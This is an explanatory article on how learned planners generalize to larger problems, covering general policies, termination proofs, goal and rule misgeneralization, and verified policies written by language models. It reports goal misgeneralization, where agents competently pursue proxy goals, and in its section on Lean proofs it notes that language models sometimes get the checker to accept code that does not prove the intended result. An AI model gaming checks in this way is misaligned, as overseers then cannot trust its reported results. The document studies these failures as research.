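# Goal and rule misgeneralization when learned planners face larger problems than in training

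## What does it mean for a learned planner to keep its goal and its rules on larger problems?

A planner is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal. A learned planner learns how to choose them from examples or from trial and error, usually on small problems such as delivering a handful of packages or solving a maze nine cells wide. People then want to use it on larger problems. Size generalization means continued success on problems larger than any in training. A planner without it may stop acting competently, or it may competently follow a goal or a rule that happened to fit the small problems but does not fit the large ones. Distinguishing these failures requires some terms, most of them from classical planning, the branch of AI that studies problems with known actions and a definite goal.

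### Domains, instances and policies

Classical planning splits a problem into a planning domain and an instance. The domain stays fixed across a whole family of problems and defines the kinds of facts and the kinds of actions. An instance adds particular objects, a starting state and a goal. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) uses a domain called Delivery, in which an agent on a grid carries packages, one at a time, to a target cell. The facts describe where the agent is, where each package lies and what the agent holds. The agent can move to a neighbouring cell, pick up a package or put one down. One instance has a 3×3 grid, three packages, a target cell in one corner and the goal of having all three packages in that cell.

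A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it changes. For example, to pick up a package, the agent must be in the package's cell and holding nothing. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state containing every goal fact. If the agent starts on the target and a package lies *k* steps away, delivering it takes 2*k* + 2 actions: *k* steps out, one to pick up, *k* steps back, and one to put down. Delivering three packages that are each two steps away takes 18 actions.

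A plan solves one instance, while a policy is a function that chooses the next action from the current state and the goal, so a single policy can serve many instances. Bonet and Geffner write their Delivery policy in terms of quantities that every instance has: whether the agent holds a package, the distance to the nearest undelivered package, the distance to the target, and the number of packages remaining. A table of named actions would not work across instances, because "pick up package 7" does not exist where there are only three packages. The policy has four rules: approach the nearest undelivered package when empty-handed, pick it up once in its cell, approach the target while holding a package, and put the package down at the target. These rules do not depend on a particular number of packages or map width, and the policy solves every Delivery instance, which makes it a general policy.

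Training uses small instances because their solutions take little computation to find and check. With *c* cells and *k* packages, Delivery has *c*^(*k*+1) states in which the agent's hands are empty and *k*·*c*^*k* in which it holds a package. On a 3×3 map, there are 8,748 states for three packages and about 66 billion for ten. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a common training method in which the network imitates an optimal planner on small instances. The paper's optimal planner was limited to 20 minutes and 64 gigabytes of memory, and the network has no solution to imitate for an instance the planner can't solve within those limits.

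Reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from rewards or costs, does not need such a teacher. Even so, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, generated every reachable state of their training instances and excluded any instance with more than 200,000 transitions (steps from one state to a possible next one). Having all the states also let them compare the learned policy's expected number of steps with the optimum across a whole validation set. In Gripper, a domain about moving balls between rooms, the training instances had one to nine balls and the test instances had 12 to 50.

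Methods that learn explicit rules also have trouble training on large instances. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) reports that two earlier methods had to expand the full state space of each training instance, which ruled out large ones. In *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan* (2026), Geffner and Bonet report that two Delivery instances on 4×4 maps produced 42,473 transitions and a logical formula of 38.2 million clauses. Training instances therefore have to be small enough to solve but large enough to show what the policy should do on larger ones.

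### Three policies, ten packages

Suppose designers train several delivery policies on instances with one, two or three packages and keep only those that solve every training instance. They then test these policies with ten packages on the same map. The complete policy delivers all ten. The wandering policy picks up a package and keeps carrying it back and forth. The parking policy delivers three packages by the shortest routes, then stays on the target cell.

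The complete policy succeeds. The wandering policy shows a capability failure, because its behaviour breaks down and serves no identifiable goal or rule. The parking policy has misgeneralized. Its behaviour is still orderly and efficient, and it fits a description ("deliver up to three") that matched the intended one as long as no instance had more than three packages.

Standard scoring does not distinguish between the two faulty policies. Researchers mostly report coverage, the share of test instances that a planner solves, and both policies have a coverage of zero on ten packages. In *PG3* (2022), for instance, which presents a method for generating policies, a run fails if the policy has no applicable action or if it exceeds a maximum number of steps. Gros and colleagues also measure average plan length, but they discard runs that time out, so the parking policy would not affect that average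 either. Researchers have to look at the runs, or at least count the delivered packages, to tell wandering from parking.

Incompetence and goal misgeneralization also have different remedies. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a planner with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions should reduce incompetence, but they can make things worse if the ratings are biased, because the planner then reaches the wrong outcome more reliably. A more accurate map might rescue the wandering policy but would not help the parking policy, which already finds its way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that incompetence leads to accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its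 skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

The parking policy may have the goal "deliver three" or the rule "after the third drop, do nothing", and the ten-package run looks the same under both descriptions. To test which it has, the designers could wait until the agent has parked, then take one package off the target and set it down elsewhere. A policy with the goal of having three packages on the target should fetch it, while a policy that merely counts its drops should stay put. But if the agent does fetch the package, its behavior fits another rule just as well: "if fewer than three packages lie on the target, run the delivery rules; otherwise wait". Each further test rules out some candidate descriptions and leaves others.

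So behaviour alone does not settle the question, at least if "goal" means more than a convenient summary of what the policy does. Ngo and colleagues say a policy has "internally-represented goals" only if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. Showing that a policy does this requires evidence about the computation inside the network.

### Definitions, and what each requires

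Most definitions of goal misgeneralization are behavioural. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designers used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent appears to optimize. Goal misgeneralization occurs when conditions change and the agent earns little of the intended reward because it capably pursues something else. For example, their game-playing agent ran to the end of a level and ignored a coin that the researchers had moved. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy goal, such as "Deliver up to three", that earns the same or nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but not after conditions change.

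Their formal version compares two explanations of an observed run *τ*. On one, the policy is an agent optimizing some reward function *R*. On the other it is a "device" *d*, a fixed policy that optimizes nothing:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The *η* terms are prior weights for how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone sees the run. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average over its test runs, the agent explanation gives a higher probability than the device explanation does.

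In an invented example for the parking policy, the reward "up to three packages" has a prior weight of 0.02, and an agent optimizing it produces the observed run with probability 0.5. This contributes 0.01 to the agent side. The fixed program "deliver, count, stop at three" has a weight of 0.005 and always produces the run, so it contributes 0.005 to the device side. If nothing else contributes much, the run counts as goal misgeneralization. If the program's weight were 0.02 instead, the same run would not count. In a case this close to the border between goal and rule, the classification depends on the choice of priors.

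Under this definition, goal-directed behaviour in the test is the evidence of competence, whether or not the policy could have delivered all ten packages. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) do require the model to have the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting. Its behaviour there must also be consistent with some other goal and inconsistent with the intended one. Their provisional test is that a model has a capability if tuning, such as a little extra training, brings it out quickly compared with learning the task from scratch. A model that breaks or acts at random does not qualify. They accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour, and they do not require the model to represent a goal internally.

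The two definitions can disagree about the parking policy. Suppose the designers train it further on a few ten-package instances. If it soon delivers all ten packages, it already had the ability, and the case meets Shah and colleagues' standard. If it needs as much training as a fresh network, perhaps because its internal count cannot go past three, the case fails that standard but may still meet Langosco and colleagues' standard. The extra training takes little compute and gives information that observing the parked agent cannot provide.

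Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, set a stricter standard. Their agent must be optimal for the intended utility throughout training, but in the new conditions it must be optimal for some other utility and very far from optimal for the intended one. This can happen under what they call goal-environment ambiguity, where two utilities have the same optimal policies on all the training distributions. Such ambiguity arises easily in Delivery. Suppose one agent earns a point for each package on the target at the end, minus a small penalty for every action except waiting. A second agent is rewarded in the same way, but for at most three packages. On instances with up to three packages, the two rewards are equal in every run, so they cannot be used to tell the two goals apart. With ten packages, the best policy under the capped reward is to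 deliver the three that take the fewest actions and then wait.

A single run is weak evidence under any of these definitions. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used many runs to record which object trained maze agents reached first in each of 276 pairs. Scores fitted to some of these choices predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, so the preferences were largely coherent. The parking policy could similarly be tested with four, seven and twenty packages on different maps. If it always stopped at three, that would rule out lucky wandering, but the goal and the rule would both remain possible explanations.

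The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralization more loosely, as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons from its training data", which covers wrong rules as well as wrong goals. A separate name is useful for the more modest finding that a planner follows the wrong rule. Rule misgeneralization, a working label and not an established term, is the consistent use of a rule that matched the intended rule only on the training instances. The intended rule is the procedure or constraint that the designers want the planner to follow at every problem size. To show rule misgeneralization, a researcher has to identify the rule the planner uses and check that it predicts behaviour on new instances, but does not have to show that the planner has a goal.

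A policy can also break a rule while keeping its goal. Suppose the designers want the agent to avoid one cell, a fire exit, and no shortest route on the training maps crosses it. On a larger map, the shortest route does cross the exit, and the policy takes it. The agent delivers all ten packages, so the run counts as a success under coverage. The policy learned to take the shortest route, but the designers wanted it to take the shortest route that avoids the exit.

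### What grows when a problem grows

A size shift occurs when a planner is used on instances with more objects, larger maps or longer plans than those it was trained on. These do not have to grow together. In the table, the target is in a corner, and the plan lengths assume that the agent starts in that corner and every package is in the opposite one.

| | Training: 3×3 map, 3 packages | Test: 3×3 map, 10 packages | Test: 10×10 map, 10 packages |
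|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (cells and packages) | 12 | 19 | 110 |
| Actions in an optimal plan | 30 | 100 | 380 |
| Most actions available in one state | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Most packages in one cell | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Cells with four neighbours | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 64 of 100 |

Gros and colleagues measure a problem's size by its number of objects, which is convenient but a little crude, because different problems can have the same count. In Childsnack, a domain about serving sandwiches, they count three objects for each child, one for each tray and sandwich, and three more. A problem with two children, two sandwiches and one tray has twelve objects, and so does one with one child, five sandwiches and one tray.

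Plan length usually rises with the number of objects, but it can also rise without extra packages. Delivering three packages on the 10×10 map can take 114 actions. Branching, the number of actions available in a state, hardly changes in Delivery unless packages pile up in one cell. In Blocksworld, where a gripper stacks blocks, branching grows with the number of blocks, since an empty gripper can pick up any of *n* single blocks. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) lists branching and the required depth of search among the shifts between instances.

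The last two rows of the table concern local patterns, or what immediately surrounds an object. No training instance had a cell holding ten packages, and cells with four neighbours, which were rare in training, are the majority on the large map. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai et al., 2020) studies graphs in which the mix of local patterns depends on graph size. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) attributes the resulting failures to this shift in local structure, not to a limit on what the network can represent.

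A failure on a larger instance does not by itself show which of these changes caused it, or whether size was a cause at all. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) varied maze size separately from loops and from the number of openings at the starting cell. Networks that handled much larger mazes still made mistakes at the training size when the start had more than one opening. An equivalent test for the parking policy would hold the map fixed and change only the number of packages.

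### Three kinds of network

Three network designs dominate the experiments, and each can process instances larger than those in training, though not necessarily correctly. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for every object and updates it by passing messages between objects that share a fact. It applies the same learned functions to every object, so it accepts any number of them, but the number of message rounds limits how far information travels. Ståhlberg and colleagues used 30 layers and note that such a network cannot compute shortest paths longer than 30. A recurrent network of the kind used for mazes applies one block of computation repeatedly, taking in the original problem each time, and the user can run it for more rounds on a harder maze. A transformer, the design behind current language models, reads the problem as a sequence of symbols and computes each output by weighing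 information from other positions. More objects or a longer plan mean a longer sequence, and staying accurate on longer sequences is called length generalization. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) draws on a theory in which length generalization depends on the task. It provably holds for some tasks under an idealized model of training, while for others transformers fail in practice.

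## Which planning rules are correct at every size, and how can that be proved?

Testing cannot show that a policy is general when a domain has infinitely many instances. But researchers in generalized planning, the study of general policies, have proved that some policies succeed at every size. Their proofs require a policy written as explicit rules or as a program, so they do not apply directly to a trained network.

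### From plans with loops to rules over features

Early researchers wrote general solutions as programs with loops. Hector Levesque's *Planning with Loops* (2005) described a planner that searched for a program that solved small cases, then tested it on a larger one. Passing this test was evidence, but not proof, that the program worked at every size. Geffner and Bonet date the start of generalized planning to work by Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues in 2009 and 2011. It included plans with loops and a model called qualitative numerical planning, in which actions raise or lower numbers by unspecified amounts. From 2018, Bonet and Geffner built on this model to write policies as rules over features. A 2021 method by Francès, Bonet and Geffner learned both the features and the rules from small instances.

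A feature is a function that gives a value to every state of every instance in the domain. Boolean features are true or false, and numerical features are whole numbers from zero up. The quantities in the Delivery policy, such as the number of packages remaining, are numerical features. Researchers usually build features from the domain's facts. Blocksworld, for example, has a fact for one block resting directly on another. Chaining these facts gives the relation "above", and counting the blocks above a given block *x* gives a numerical feature.

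A rule has a condition and an effect. The condition can test whether a Boolean feature is true and whether a numerical feature is zero or positive. The effect lists the features that must change and the direction of each change, and all other features must keep their values. The policy permits any action whose result fits one of its rules. It may permit several actions in one state, so it solves an instance only if every run it permits ends at the goal.

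*Learning General Policies From Examples* breaks this requirement into three conditions. The policy must be closed, meaning it always permits some action until the agent reaches the goal. It must be safe, meaning it never leads to a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. It must also be acyclic, meaning no run goes on forever.

### Clearing a block

A small Blocksworld task shows what a proof for every size looks like. A gripper can lift a block only if nothing rests on it, and can then put it on the table or on another clear block. The goal is to have nothing on top of block *x*. The policy uses two features: *H*, which is true when the gripper holds a block, and *n*, the number of blocks above *x*. It has two rules:

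$$\{\neg H,\; n>0\}\mapsto\{H,\; n\!\downarrow\}\qquad\qquad \{H\}\mapsto\{\neg H\}$$

Under the pick-up rule, an empty gripper takes a block from above *x*. This block has to be the top one in the tower because the others are covered. Under the put-down rule, the gripper releases its block without changing *n*, so the block must go somewhere other than *x*'s tower.

To prove that every run ends, let *h* be 1 when the gripper holds a block and 0 when it does not, and define

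$$V = 2n + h$$

A pick-up lowers *n* by one and raises *h* by one, so *V* falls by one. A put-down leaves *n* alone and lowers *h* by one, so *V* again falls by one. Since *V* is a whole number that cannot go below zero, no run can continue forever. With blocks *a*, *b* and *c* stacked in that order on *x*, the run looks like this:

| Action | Gripper | *n* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | empty | 3 | 6 |
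| Pick up *c* | holds *c* | 2 | 5 |
| Put *c* on the table | empty | 2 | 4 |
| Pick up *b* | holds *b* | 1 | 3 |
| Put *b* on the table | empty | 1 | 2 |
| Pick up *a* | holds *a* | 0 | 1 |

The policy is also closed. If the gripper is empty and *x* is not clear, the gripper can lift the top block above *x*. If the gripper is full, it can put its block on the table, which always has room. The policy is safe because the agent can undo any Blocksworld action, so the domain has no dead ends. Every run therefore ends with *x* clear. The argument doesn't depend on *n* or on the number of other blocks, so it holds for any number of blocks. If the gripper starts empty and there is at least one block above *x*, a run takes 2*n* − 1 actions. No plan is shorter, because the gripper has to lift all *n* blocks one at a time.

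The rule "pick up the block resting directly on *x*" chooses the same action as the correct policy when there is one block above *x*. When there are two, the block directly on *x* has another block on it, so the gripper cannot lift it and the agent stops before doing anything. If every training instance has only two blocks, this rule and the correct one choose the same action in every training state.

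A learner might even be biased toward the wrong rule, because "blocks directly on *x*" is a simpler feature than "blocks above *x*", which requires chaining. The learning method in *Learning General Policies From Examples* starts from a large pool of candidate features and discards any feature that matches a simpler one on all the training states. If it were trained only on two-block instances, it would discard "blocks above *x*", the correct feature, before learning began.

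### Proving that a policy stops

The quantity *V* works for this one policy. A more general test checks whether a policy is structurally terminating, which means that the way its rules change its features makes an endless run impossible, whatever the features mean. The test relies on each numerical feature having a smallest and a largest value in any one instance, so a feature that decreases infinitely often in an endless run must also increase infinitely often.

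Srivastava and colleagues' algorithm, Sieve, uses this fact. It draws a graph with one node for each combination of variable values (true or false, zero or positive) and an arrow for each change that a rule allows. The graph for the clear-*x* policy has four nodes and a single loop, on which the gripper alternates between empty and full while *n* stays positive. Each trip around the loop includes a pick-up, which lowers *n*, and nothing on the loop raises *n*. Sieve therefore deletes the pick-up arrow, which leaves no loop, and accepts the policy. If the put-down rule instead let *n* change freely, the agent could put a block back on *x*'s tower and pick it up again forever. Sieve would reject that policy, because a step on the loop might raise *n* and so no arrow could be deleted.

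This check of four nodes covers towers of every height. Its running time depends on the number of features, not the height, and doubles with each feature added. *Learning General Policies From Examples* introduces a faster test that ranks the features. In its example policy for Gripper, a robot picks up balls in room A and drops them in room B. The number of balls in room A never rises. The number of balls held rises only when the number in room A falls. The robot leaves room A only while holding a ball and returns only when empty-handed. The lowest-ranked feature, the number of balls in room A, cannot keep changing forever, and each other feature can do so only if a lower-ranked one does, so the run must end. The ranking test misses some policies that do terminate. Geffner and Bonet note that if actions change features by fixed, known amounts instead of unspecified ones, termination becomes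 undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every policy.

A policy can always stop and still fail to reach the goal. This is true of the rule about the block directly on *x*, and of the parking policy, which delivers three packages and then waits. Whether a policy stops at the goal depends on what the domain's actions do, and people have mostly worked that out by hand. For example, *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) covers domains in which actions have uncertain outcomes. In one of them, monkeys may block a bridge and swimming may kill the traveller. The proof for that domain shows that deaths from swimming are the only dead ends, and that the traveller can always make progress towards an open bridge by walking or by moving a monkey.

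### When checking small cases is enough

Success on small instances does not normally prove that a plan works on large ones, but Yuxiao Hu and Hector Levesque identified an exception in 2010. In what they called one-dimensional problems, a plan that works at all sizes up to a certain finite bound also works at all larger sizes. Only one quantity in these problems has no upper limit. Actions can lower it by one but cannot raise it, and the plan can test only whether it is zero. Everything else, including the plan's own memory, has a finite number of possible values.

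A simplified version of the argument, for a plan without random choices, shows why. Suppose the plan has *m* memory states and the other facts have *f* possible combinations, so that there are *K* = *m*·*f* configurations. All instances start in the same configuration, *c*₀, and differ only in the initial value *N* of the unlimited quantity. Let *c*ᵢ be the configuration just after the quantity falls for the *i*-th time. As long as the quantity is positive, the plan acts the same way whether 5 or 5,000 remain, so the sequence *c*₀, *c*₁, *c*₂, … is the same for every *N*. The quantity reaches zero in configuration *c*_N.

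There are only *K* configurations, so the sequence must repeat one within its first *K* + 1 terms, and it cycles from then on. So for any *N* larger than *K*, some smaller instance reaches zero in the same configuration, and the two runs are identical from there. If the plan halts or gets stuck in a loop before reaching zero, it also does so in some instance with *N* at most *K*. Checking the instances from 0 to *K* therefore covers all of them.

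The clear-*x* task fits these conditions if the agent always puts blocks on the table. The policy has no memory, and *H* is the only other fact that matters, so *K* is 2. If the policy succeeds with zero, one and two blocks above *x*, it must therefore succeed with any number.

The conditions are strict because a policy that could test whether *n* equals 1,000 could pass every smaller test and then do something else. The rule about the block directly on *x* violates the conditions in this way, because it works at *n* = 1 but not at *n* = 2. A parking policy that counts its deliveries needs at least four memory states, for zero, one, two and three. In a one-dimensional version of Delivery, with all the packages in one place, *K* would then be at least four, and the check would include the four-package instance that the policy fails. But a trained network can have so many internal states that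 the bound is useless in practice. Larger maps also add another quantity without an upper limit. Outside the one-dimensional class, larger tests provide only statistical evidence.

### Learning policies from example plans

A program can search for the right rules when people don't know them. The method in *Learning General Policies From Examples* starts with a planner's solution to one training instance and treats each step of that plan as good. It then selects features from the pool so that every good step changes at least one of them and they distinguish goal states from other states. It adds only features that let the policy pass the ranking test, so any policy it produces must terminate.

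The program then turns each good step into a rule by removing the exact numbers, so that the rule can apply to other sizes. For example, picking up *c* when three blocks stand on *x* becomes "gripper empty, *n* positive: gripper full, *n* falls". Next, the program runs the policy on the training instances. If the policy has no action for some state, the planner supplies another good step. If the policy leads to a dead end, the program marks the last step as bad and looks for features that separate it from the good ones. It repeats this until the policy solves the training set or the search fails.

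For the clear-*x* task, the program needed one seven-step plan and about ten seconds to choose two features from a pool of 13,579 and produce two rules. Across 34 domains, it found policies that solved the whole training set in 20, and in 14 of those 20 it generalized from a single plan. It failed in the other 14 domains, three times because it timed out and 11 times because the pool contained no feature that changed during some good step. The pool's logical language uses only two variables at a time, a limit that graph-network policies share, but some domains require relating three or more objects. In Logistics, for example, a policy must recognize whether a truck's location is in the same city as a package's destination.

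Bonet and Geffner also tested 14 of the learned policies on much larger instances. Coverage was 100% for 13 of them and 41.7% for Childsnack. A short search could take over whenever a policy had no suitable action, so coverage somewhat overstates how well the policies work alone and can hide gaps in their rules. Ten policies never needed the search. The full Blocksworld policy, trained on five instances with ten blocks, needed it on some instances with 20 to 45 blocks. Two policies trained on a sliding-tile puzzle with a 3×3 board needed it on some larger boards, from 4×4 to 6×6.

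A large number of rules can also be a sign of overfitting. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target cells. A policy for small Sokoban puzzles with a single box (a "stone") had 50 rules for only eight training instances, and Bonet and Geffner themselves describe it as "highly over fit". By contrast, the two clear-*x* rules solved all 53 of their training instances. A person can read two rules and prove them correct, as above, but would struggle to do so with 50.

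### Limits on general policies

Some domains have general policies but no efficient policy that always finds the shortest plan. In Blocksworld, one can solve every instance by moving all the blocks to the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, but the procedure wastes moves by taking apart towers that were already correct. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that researchers believe have none. An efficient optimal policy would be such a method, because running it would produce a shortest plan.

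Optimal planning is NP-hard in Logistics and in Grid, a domain about keys and locked doors. Ståhlberg and colleagues point out that this is a problem for reinforcement learning, which usually penalizes every action and so trains a network to find the shortest plans. The network may find them on small instances, but no compact policy is likely to find them at every size. In these domains the training objective favours behaviour that cannot generalize, even though a policy that produces longer plans could.

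In other domains, it is hard to solve the instances at all. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with problem size. *ASNets* (2019), which presents a neural network design for generalized planning, reports that training produced no reliable Sokoban policy and cites this complexity as a reason to doubt that any polynomial-time general policy exists.

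Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, proved that the length of every run of a structurally terminating policy is polynomial in the number of objects, because the policy has a fixed set of features and each feature can take only polynomially many values. If such a policy solved every solvable Sokoban level, running it would determine in polynomial time whether any given level has a solution. That problem is PSPACE-complete, and almost no researcher expects PSPACE-complete problems to be solvable in polynomial time.

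To reach harder domains, Drexler and colleagues added a "choose" rule, which lets a policy try several objects in turn and backtrack when one fails. In Sokoban, a push can trap a box for good, so the policy may have to try another box. With choose rules, a policy can solve some classes of problems in NP, where a proposed solution is quick to check but may be slow to find. Such policies still cannot solve Sokoban in general unless NP equals PSPACE. They also cannot solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, because its shortest solution for *d* disks takes 2^*d* − 1 moves, which grows faster than any polynomial. A short recursive program solves that puzzle at every size, so the limit there comes from requiring structural termination.

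These limits apply to whole domains. A policy can still solve a narrower class, such as Sokoban levels with one box, but anyone proving this has to state which class the proof covers.

### Policies written by language models

In 2026 several groups had language models write general policies and used other programs to check them. In this work, "proved" can refer to different guarantees. In the workshop paper *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.5 to propose features and rules. A verifier then followed every run that the policy permitted on each training instance. If it found a loop or a state with no permitted action, it returned that failure to the model, which revised the policy. This proves that the policy solves the training instances, but not that it solves any others. They checked larger instances by running the policy once on each.

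The policies solved 1,370 of 1,410 generated test instances in 15 domains. All 40 failures were among the 100 test instances of Driverlog, in which drivers walk to trucks and deliver packages. The verifier had proved the Driverlog policy correct on all 100 training instances, and the policy had also solved all 100 validation instances. The authors traced the failures to a feature that measures the shortest distance from any driver to any driver's destination. If one driver stands at another driver's destination, the distance is zero, even if both drivers are in the wrong place. The validation instances had more locations and packages than the training instances but only one or two drivers, while the larger test instances had two to four. This may be why validation did not reveal the problem.

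The later work with choose rules gives a stronger but still partial guarantee. A language model again wrote the policies, while a second one looked for instances where they failed. Drexler and colleagues proved that each accepted policy terminates on every instance of its domain, whatever the size, but their proof that it reaches the goal covers only the training instances. The policies solved 1,709 of 1,890 test instances from two benchmark collections.

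For Sokoban, the language model wrote a separate policy for each of two collections of levels, one with 18 rules and one with 182. The verifier proved the 18-rule policy correct on 1,331 training levels and the 182-rule policy correct on 892. The complexity result implies that each policy still fails on some solvable level, unless NP equals PSPACE.

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) obtained proofs that cover infinitely many instances. A conventional program translates the planning domain into Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then writes a program that takes an instance and returns a plan. The model must also prove that, for every starting state and goal that satisfy a list of constraints, each action in the returned plan is possible when its turn comes and the final state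 satisfies the goal. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks the proof.

This succeeded in 12 of 13 domains, including Blocksworld, Delivery and Logistics. Writing a program and its proof took between 9 and 54 minutes. Earlier automatic methods had handled only simple cases, such as clearing a single block or Logistics with one vehicle. The model found no proof for the remaining domain, Transport, although its program solved all the easy and medium competition instances it was tested on. For every domain except Rovers, people had already proved by hand that a similar program was complete, so the model was mostly formalizing strategies already known to work.

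Language models sometimes get Lean to accept code that does not establish the intended result. Stein and colleagues therefore checked that the final theorem matched the one they had asked for word for word and that the proof used no extra axioms. They also rebuilt and rechecked the whole file from scratch. After these checks, the guarantee does not depend on trusting the language model. It covers the program the model wrote, but not plans the model might produce directly.

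The guarantee depends on the constraints, which people wrote. In Spanner, a worker collects spanners along a path and uses each one to tighten a single nut. The constraints require, among other things, at least as many spanners as nuts and a path without cycles. If the constraints are too loose and admit an unsolvable instance, no proof can exist, so people will probably notice the mistake. If they are too tight, the proof succeeds but covers fewer instances than people may assume. The constraints can also be hard to write. Stein and colleagues left out two domains, Minigrid and Visitall, because specifying which instances are solvable was not straightforward.

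A proof also covers only the stated goal. The clear-*x* policy always ends with *x* clear, but its put-down rule lets the agent place blocks on any other tower. Suppose the designers also wanted a second block, *y*, to stay clear but never wrote this down. With one block above *x*, the agent reaches the goal as soon as it lifts that block, so it never puts anything down and *y* stays clear. With two or more, it has to put blocks down and may put them on *y*. The proof is still valid at every size, but the policy is certain to keep *y* clear only in the smallest instances.

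## Why can a network that solves every small instance have learned the wrong rule?

The proofs in the previous section apply to policies that a person can read. For a trained network, we usually have only a record of success on small instances, and infinitely many rules fit any such record. For example, given a general policy for Delivery and any number *N*, a second policy could choose the same actions on instances with up to *N* objects but wait forever on larger ones. No training set of instances up to size *N* can distinguish the two, even if it contains all of them. Adding larger instances can rule out this second policy, but not a similar one that starts waiting at a still larger size.

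A sensible learner probably wouldn't pick a policy with an arbitrary cutoff, but the learner itself has to exclude that policy, because the policy fits the training data perfectly. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes the same point about machine learning in general. Any number of models fit a given data set and behave differently on new cases, so every learning method needs an inductive bias, a built-in restriction or preference that selects among them. In a neural network, this bias comes from the design, the starting weights, the training method and any penalty on the weights. Some wrong rules also have no cutoff. For example, "Pick up the block resting directly on *x*" is a natural rule that fits every two-block instance.

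The standard guarantees of statistical learning theory do not apply here, because they assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* that the two distributions do not overlap when the test graphs are larger than all the training graphs.

### Counting edges

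In one small case, the whole set of rules that fit the training data can be written down. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined in pairs by edges, and a node's degree is the number of edges it has. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, by Yehudai and colleagues, analyses a one-layer graph network that has to count edges. At each node the network computes *a* times the degree plus *b*, and it adds up the results. Every edge has two ends, so in a graph with *n* nodes and *m* edges the degrees sum to 2*m*, and the output is

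$$2ma + nb$$

The right rule is *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 0, which gives *m* on every graph. But suppose every training graph has 10 nodes and 15 edges. Then any pair with 30*a* + 10*b* = 15 fits perfectly, and these pairs disagree on a graph with 100 nodes and 450 edges:

| *a* | *b* | Output for 10 nodes, 15 edges | Output for 100 nodes, 450 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 450 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 15 | 150 |
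| 0.41 | 0.27 | 15 | 395 |

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5, the network ignores edges and multiplies the number of nodes by 1.5. This is an especially clear case of rule misgeneralization because two numbers specify the rule and let us predict the network's answer on every graph.

The last row gives the rounded values of *a* and *b* that training reaches if all the weights start at zero. The network has three weights: one for the node itself, one for its neighbours (*a*) and a constant. The first and third add up to *b*. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In this example that direction never changes, and the neighbour weight moves three times as far as each of the others. Training therefore follows a straight line from the starting point and stops at the nearest solution. It stops at the right rule only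 if the starting weights satisfy one particular equation, and randomly drawn weights do so with probability zero. Yehudai and colleagues use this argument to show that training ends at a non-generalizing solution with probability 1.

The result requires all the training graphs to have the same ratio of nodes to edges, but they can be any size. If every node has exactly three edges, then *m* = 1.5*n*, and the rule "1.5 times the number of nodes" is exact even on a graph with a million nodes, so training on larger graphs of this kind does not remove the ambiguity. Adding a single graph of the same size but with a different ratio does. For example, a graph with 10 nodes and 20 edges adds the equation 40*a* + 10*b* = 20, which leaves *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 0 as the only solution, and gradient descent then finds it.

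### Local patterns

Deeper networks respond to more than the degree of each node, and the ambiguity is harder to remove in them. Yehudai and colleagues use a node's *d*-pattern to describe what a network with *d* layers can detect around that node. The 0-pattern is the node's label. For larger *d*, the *d*-pattern consists of the node's (*d* − 1)-pattern and the number of neighbours that have each (*d* − 1)-pattern. If all nodes have the same label, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern also includes the neighbours' degrees. If the graph of a Delivery instance joins each package to its cell, a cell with ten packages has a 1-pattern that never occurs in instances with three packages.

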